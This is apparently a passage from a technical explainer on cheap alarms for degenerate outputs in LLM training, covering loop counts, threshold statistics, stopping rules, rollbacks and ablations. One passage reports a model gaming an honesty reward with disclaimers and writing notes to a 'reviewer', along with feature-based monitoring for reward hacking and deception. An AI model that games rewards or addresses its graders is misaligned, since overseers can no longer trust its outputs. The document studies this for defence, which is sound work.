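Even a true alarm doesn't show which fault a run has. Suppose contradictory targets make up a quarter of all faults and the alarm responds equally to every kind. If 24% of alarms are true, only 6% of all alarms involve contradictory targets. To identify contradictory targets, a developer needs a signal that is more common with them than with other faults, not just more common in faulty runs than in healthy ones. Entropy is a weak candidate because it can rise with the updates that YSS and colleagues filtered out or with a mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, and it can fall with long SFT or successful learning.

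In these experiments, researchers established causes by changing one thing at a time. Wang attributed the collapse to the division by the standard deviation because removing that step alone prevented the collapse. The alarm had gone off in runs that used the division, but it would have gone off in any run that met the three conditions, whatever the cause.

There is almost no evidence that these symptoms give early warning when a run has contradictory targets. None of these tests compared runs with contradictory labels to otherwise identical runs with consistent ones. In SFT, contradictory labels should make answers inconsistent without causing a sudden collapse that the symptoms could predict. Answer thrashing can point to a wrong label, but Anthropic's reports don't show whether it begins before quality falls.

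The best direct evidence is for reward hacking and comes from Wang's held-out runs, but it covers only one hack, which the designer understood. The alarm used the hacked score as one of its conditions. A developer who doesn't know which score a model will exploit can't build that condition in advance, and fluent hacks may not show up in entropy or length. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so an alarm set to detect a drop in reward would never have fired.

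Overoptimization poses the same problem, because the measured reward is still rising when true quality begins to fall. A lead time measured back from a drop in reward is therefore meaningless. A rise in KL doesn't by itself show that quality is falling either, because KL usually grows both before and after quality peaks. A developer could use Gao and colleagues' curves to predict the peak, but only after fitting them to similar runs with an independent measure of quality.

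That measure also has to be precise enough to show when the decline began. With 36 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so a real fall of 5 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points. When Verma repeated an evaluation with 500 questions, the search agent's best scores dropped by 7 to 11 points.

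## How can a cheap alarm be built, and what should follow when it fires?

Five hundred test prompts are enough for an alarm on broken text, though too few to measure small changes in accuracy. If a healthy model loops on 1% of them, a rise to 5% would increase the count from about 5 to about 25. The developer runs the same prompts on successive checkpoints, counts the failures, and investigates when the count reaches a limit chosen before the run.

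### Prompts, settings and measures

The prompts should resemble the model's real tasks, include some hard ones, and be kept out of the training data. They should also require long answers. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a report on a model that transcribes Thai documents, describes a pilot with 160 prompts and a limit of 6,144 tokens. Some Markdown and JSON answers reached the limit, but short HTML tables never did. A prompt set of only such tables would have produced no truncated answers.

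Developers should run each prompt at two temperatures, such as zero (greedy decoding) and the temperature users will get. In the Typhoon pilot, truncated answers became rarer as the temperature rose. In early reinforcement learning runs at temperature 1, truncated answers were rare in the rollouts, but repetition under greedy decoding did not decrease. Other settings also differed between those runs, but a developer who looked only at the rollouts could have missed the repetition. The sampled answers are also useful because they are more likely to contain gibberish, and comparing them with the greedy ones gives a rough measure of inconsistency.

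Repetition penalties should be off during the test, because a strong one would break loops and make the model look healthier than it is. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that some loops still ran to the length limit under several mild penalties. Under a stronger penalty, which grows each time a token appears, loops still locked temporarily, in one case as late as the 86th repetition, before the penalty broke them.

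Four counts cover most degenerate outputs: loops, truncated answers, answers with no extractable result, and answers with characters from the wrong alphabet. *JT-DA* (2025), a report on a model for analysing tables, used a simple rule for loops and discarded reasoning in which runs of ten tokens repeated more than 20 times. Some faults need their own rule. *ROSS* (2026) describes a mathematics model that, after reinforcement learning, kept restating its boxed answer at the end of its responses. *ROSS* counted a response as repetitive if it contained at least five boxed answers, and 84.5% of responses did, with an average of 628 boxes each.

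Milder repetition makes a poor alarm because it can increase in a successful run. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Accuracy rose, but the model also repeated its answer more often. On the same prompt, successful rollouts repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones. *CLORE* (2026) also found more repeated phrases after GRPO than in the base model. The alarm should therefore count only clearly broken answers.

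### Setting the threshold

If each of n prompts fails independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. Adding up these chances from 12 upwards shows how an alarm with a threshold of 12 would behave on 500 prompts:

| True loop rate | Expected loops | Chance that the alarm fires |
|---|---|---|
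| 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 30% |
| 3% | 15 | 82% |
| 5% | 25 | 99.9% |

The alarm rarely fires when the rate is 1% and rarely misses a rise to 5%, but it would miss most increases to 2%. Detecting those reliably would take several times as many prompts.

The alarm's threshold must be based on the starting checkpoint's normal rate, because normal rates differ widely between models. *GVS5H* (2026) tested models on coding tasks and found that none of GPT-5.6-Terra's 500 single-call answers reached the length limit, while 124 of Qwen3.8-27B's did. An alarm set at 12 truncated answers would fire at every check of Qwen3.8-27B. With a baseline of 124, a false-alarm rate near 0.5% would require a threshold of about 150.

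A small baseline sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the loop rate. Five loops in 500 sampled answers are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.3%, and at 2.3% the alarm would fire at about half of all checks. Using more prompts, or sampling several answers to each prompt, would narrow that range.

The alarm is much less reliable if prompts don't loop independently. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 templates with ten variants each, and all ten variants of a template loop or none do. The chance of a false alarm at a loop rate of 1% then rises from 0.5% to 9%, and the chance of missing a rise to 5% goes from 0.1% to 28%. Near-duplicate prompts therefore use compute without adding much information, and so do repeated samples of a prompt that nearly always loops.

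Over a run with two temperatures and 15 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm can rise to 14%. Retesting on fresh prompts before stopping the run would catch most false alarms.

A log of which prompts fail allows a closer comparison than the totals do. Suppose the count rises from 5 to 12 because nine prompts began to loop and two stopped. If the underlying rate of looping had not changed, each of these 11 prompts would have been as likely to start looping as to stop, and nine or more would have started only about 3% of the time.

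### What it costs

Running 500 prompts at two temperatures gives 1,000 answers. If they average 1,000 tokens, a check takes a million tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* measured about 100 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter model on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a check would take 2.8 hours, or 11 hours if every answer ran to a limit of 4,000 tokens. Software that generates many answers in parallel is much faster, and a tenfold gain would cut the typical check to about 17 minutes.

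Checks also have to be frequent. The collapse that Luo and colleagues observed in on-policy distillation took only about 30 training steps, so a test every 50 steps could have missed its onset. Reinforcement learning already generates rollouts during training, so counting loops in them takes almost no extra compute. *Long-MDR*, for example, collected 512 rollouts at every step. But the prompts change from step to step, so a harder batch can look like a fault, and comparing checkpoints still requires the fixed set.

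### Rules for stopping an answer

Some developers stop broken answers while the model is still writing them. An early example is *Nougat* (2023), a model that converts scanned academic papers into text. It sometimes alternated between two sentences with small changes in wording, which a search for exact repeats would miss. *Nougat* therefore used a signal based on the score of the most likely token, and classified an answer as repetitive if the signal fell below 6.75 and stayed there. To stop an answer early, it applied half that threshold to the last 200 tokens.

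*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a similar rule for training a large reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, complex prompts led to extremely long, repetitive answers whose large gradients threatened to destabilise the model. Matching strings didn't work well, because the patterns varied too much. The developers noticed that token probabilities soar once a loop begins, so they halted generation when

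3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99

They report that the rule prevented the instability and sped up generation. If a loop starts at token 5,000, the rule can stop it soon after token 8,000, which saves up to 80% of the tokens under a limit of 40,000. Ordinary prose is very unlikely to trigger it. Even if each token had an independent 99% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that all the tokens in a given stretch of 3,000 would exceed it is less than one in a trillion. But copying a long file accurately might trigger the rule, and a loop would continue if it had one less certain token in every few thousand.

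Such a rule also measures how often the model loops, provided the software logs every halt along with the prompt. Without that log, average answer length and the truncation rate would both improve even though the model looped as often as before.

### Rolling back a run

*Long-MDR* combines a trigger for the whole run with an automatic response. It compares moving averages of entropy and of the outcome score, which a judge model gives to each final answer, with their values w updates earlier. The trigger requires both

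fall in average entropy ≥ δ_H

change in average outcome score ≤ δ_a, up or down

for a set number of consecutive checks. Here δ_H and δ_a are tolerances that the developer chooses. When the trigger fires, the software restores the model and the optimiser, which stores information about recent updates, from a checkpoint before the collapse. It then resumes training with a stronger bonus for entropy and lowers the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

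In the published run, training resumed from step 20, entropy eventually recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation. This is one run with two changes made at once, so it can't show which change helped or how often the method works. Repeating five steps took a moderate amount of time, about two hours of rollouts, since each step's rollouts took about 25 minutes at that stage.

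Anthropic's best-known rollback began with a very different signal, reward hacking. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of it. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had apparently carried over from tasks whose prompts did. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

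The notes and disclaimers were readable text, so none of the four counts would have detected them. A fixed prompt set could still help, because a script can list the words and phrases whose frequency has risen most since the starting checkpoint. The word "reviewer" should stand out if no prompt mentions a reviewer. This takes no extra generation, but someone has to read the list.

Rolling back without changing the training would probably lead to the same fault again. The change can be to something other than the data, such as the reward model. MiniMax monitored whether answers were growing longer to earn a higher score from its reward model without any gain in task success. When they were, it immediately recalibrated the reward model, because testing that model before training had often failed to prevent the problem.

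### Distress as a search tool

Signs of distress are more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for deciding whether to stop a run. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored internal features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an uninteresting explanation, such as a model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

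A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. In a sample of 100,000, that is about 1,000 transcripts per feature even if nothing is wrong, so sorting the flagged transcripts matters as much as flagging them.

In one flagged transcript, the task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while the model considered this workaround. The workaround was a valid solution, so counting loops or failed answers would not have revealed the bug. Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

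According to the system card, Anthropic sometimes used indicators of negative affect to find and fix poorly framed tasks. Separate text-based monitors flagged negative affect in 3.6% of training environments. Repeated failure was a major cause, and some of those environments were broken. Looping thoughts and other reasoning failures accounted for most of the strongly negative cases. A smaller group came from tasks about users in distress, whose mood the model sometimes mirrored. Anyone using the model's negative affect to look for broken tasks should first set that group aside.

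Anthropic never used the feature activity directly as a training signal, although it sometimes fixed the problems that the monitoring revealed. Training against the features could have taught the model to suppress them while the broken tasks remained.

### When the alarm fires

Before investigating, the developer should protect the last checkpoint that passed, since many training scripts delete old ones automatically. The investigation starts with trying to reproduce the result by running the suspect checkpoint and the starting checkpoint side by side with the current software. If the starting checkpoint now loops more than it did before, the test has changed and the model may be fine. When an evaluation no longer reproduces, Verma recommends checking the sample size, the decoding settings and the program that extracts answers.

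The next step is to change the decoding settings. If the loops occur only under greedy decoding, the top continuations may have had similar probabilities. Gibberish at every temperature makes damaged weights or a software fault more likely. This test takes minutes, as do the checks for end tokens, templates and compression.

If the failure persists after those checks, the developer can use the log to see whether the failing prompts are concentrated in one category. Suppose 15 of 25 loops come from a category that contains 50 of the 500 prompts, when an even spread would put about 2.5 there. The developer can then search the training data for the examples most similar to the failing prompts and look for contradictory answers, wrong labels or repeated text. If the failures are spread evenly, a setting that affects the whole run is a more likely cause.

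MiniMax found a cause of this sort while extending its length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Outputs from synthetic reasoning data became repetitive and similar to one another. Continued training on that data harmed the model, so the developers reduced its share of the training mix.

Where the failure appears in an answer can help too. At each new length limit, the later parts of MiniMax's answers eventually turned into garbled text. The developers found that wrong answers were growing faster than correct ones and reaching the limit sooner, so large penalties accumulated on the last parts of long answers. Their countermeasures included halting loops early, changing how the code averaged the loss, and making updates smaller.

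To test whether two signals conflict, a developer has to run an ablation, which means removing one signal and training again. Suppose a model starts producing loops in a run that combines a reward for correct answers with a bonus for length. The developer restarts twice from a checkpoint shortly before the loops began, once with only the correctness reward and once with only the bonus. If the loops return with the bonus alone, the bonus rewards them, and a conflict isn't needed to explain them. If they return only when both rewards are present, a conflict becomes much more plausible. For SFT, the developer instead trains on each of the two datasets separately, for as many steps as the combined run. Each version needs at least two random seeds, because an unstable run may collapse with one seed but not another.

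Comparing gradients can sometimes narrow the search before these runs. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two losses with respect to the weights. Their cosine is

g₁ · g₂ ÷ (‖g₁‖ · ‖g₂‖)

A negative value means a small step to lower one loss would raise the other. For example, with two weights, if g₁ is (3, 1) and g₂ is (−2, 1), the cosine is −0.71. A step against their sum, (1, 2), lowers the first loss and leaves the second unchanged, to a first approximation.

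A negative cosine between the two gradients can occur without a harmful conflict. At the minimum of a combined loss, the gradients must cancel, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. Their size helps distinguish the cases, because both should become small when the targets are compatible, while contradictory labels leave two large gradients that cancel. The best comparison uses both failing and ordinary prompts, at a checkpoint from before the failure. Each comparison needs enough examples to average out the noise. At 16 bits per number, one full gradient of a 4-billion-parameter model takes 8 gigabytes, so using only a few layers saves memory.

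For on-policy distillation, a test that takes less compute is to check whether repetitive tokens have a larger average advantage than ordinary ones, as Luo and colleagues found. The trainer already calculates each token's advantage, so the comparison requires only a detector that marks the repeated passages.

Someone also has to act on the result. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A smaller team could require each dismissal to include a written reason and the result of at least one of the tests above.

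### Training against the symptom

Penalising loops is the quickest response to them, but it can silence the alarm without removing the cause. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how strongly a penalty can suppress a marker. The penalty reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to how many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contained. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Part of the drop came from shorter answers, but the rate per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21.

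The penalty reduced visible hesitation, as the developers intended, but the count of hesitation words no longer shows how often the model is unsure. A model could learn to drop the words and still go over the same step several times. Similarly, a model can avoid a penalty on exact repeats by rewording them.

Masking bad answers has a related weakness, since it removes the incentive to avoid them. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze points out that users don't filter the model's answers the way the trainer does, so they see the faults that training ignored.

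There are still good reasons to remove or penalise loops. They waste compute, and their gradients can destabilise a run, as MiniMax found. They can also do harm in SFT even when the final result is correct. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained coding agents on attempts that had passed every unit test. Some of these attempts contained long loops, usually of reading files piece by piece, and training on them could severely degrade performance. That harm outweighs the benefit of keeping such attempts just to preserve an alarm. The researchers removed any attempt that repeated the same action three times in a row or contained at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

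A penalty isn't always necessary. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), an agent trained by SFT often failed because it repeated the same search or returned to the same web page. Reinforcement learning removed this behavior by rewarding only the outcome, with no penalty for length or repetition. A drop in loops is better evidence of real improvement when the reward doesn't target them.

If a penalty is necessary, the developer should keep some measures that the training doesn't target. The simplest is a count of loops taken before any filter removes them. *Long-MDR* deducts 0.1 points from unsuccessful attempts that repeat stock phrases, but its rollback trigger uses the raw outcome score, so the deductions can't mask a plateau or create a false one. A second loop detector, kept out of the reward, can look for repeated meaning instead of repeated wording. It will still become less informative if the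 developer keeps adjusting the penalty until that detector stops firing too.

Rerunning the logged failing prompts is a more direct test of whether the cause is gone. Suppose 25 prompts looped before the penalty and 5 do afterwards. If the model now answers most of the other 20 correctly, the loops were probably the main obstacle. If it gives short wrong answers, the penalty has stopped the loops without fixing the underlying difficulty. The developer can also train a copy for a few dozen steps without the penalty. If loops return quickly, that suggests the original cause is still there. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the cause is gone, because the run is so short.
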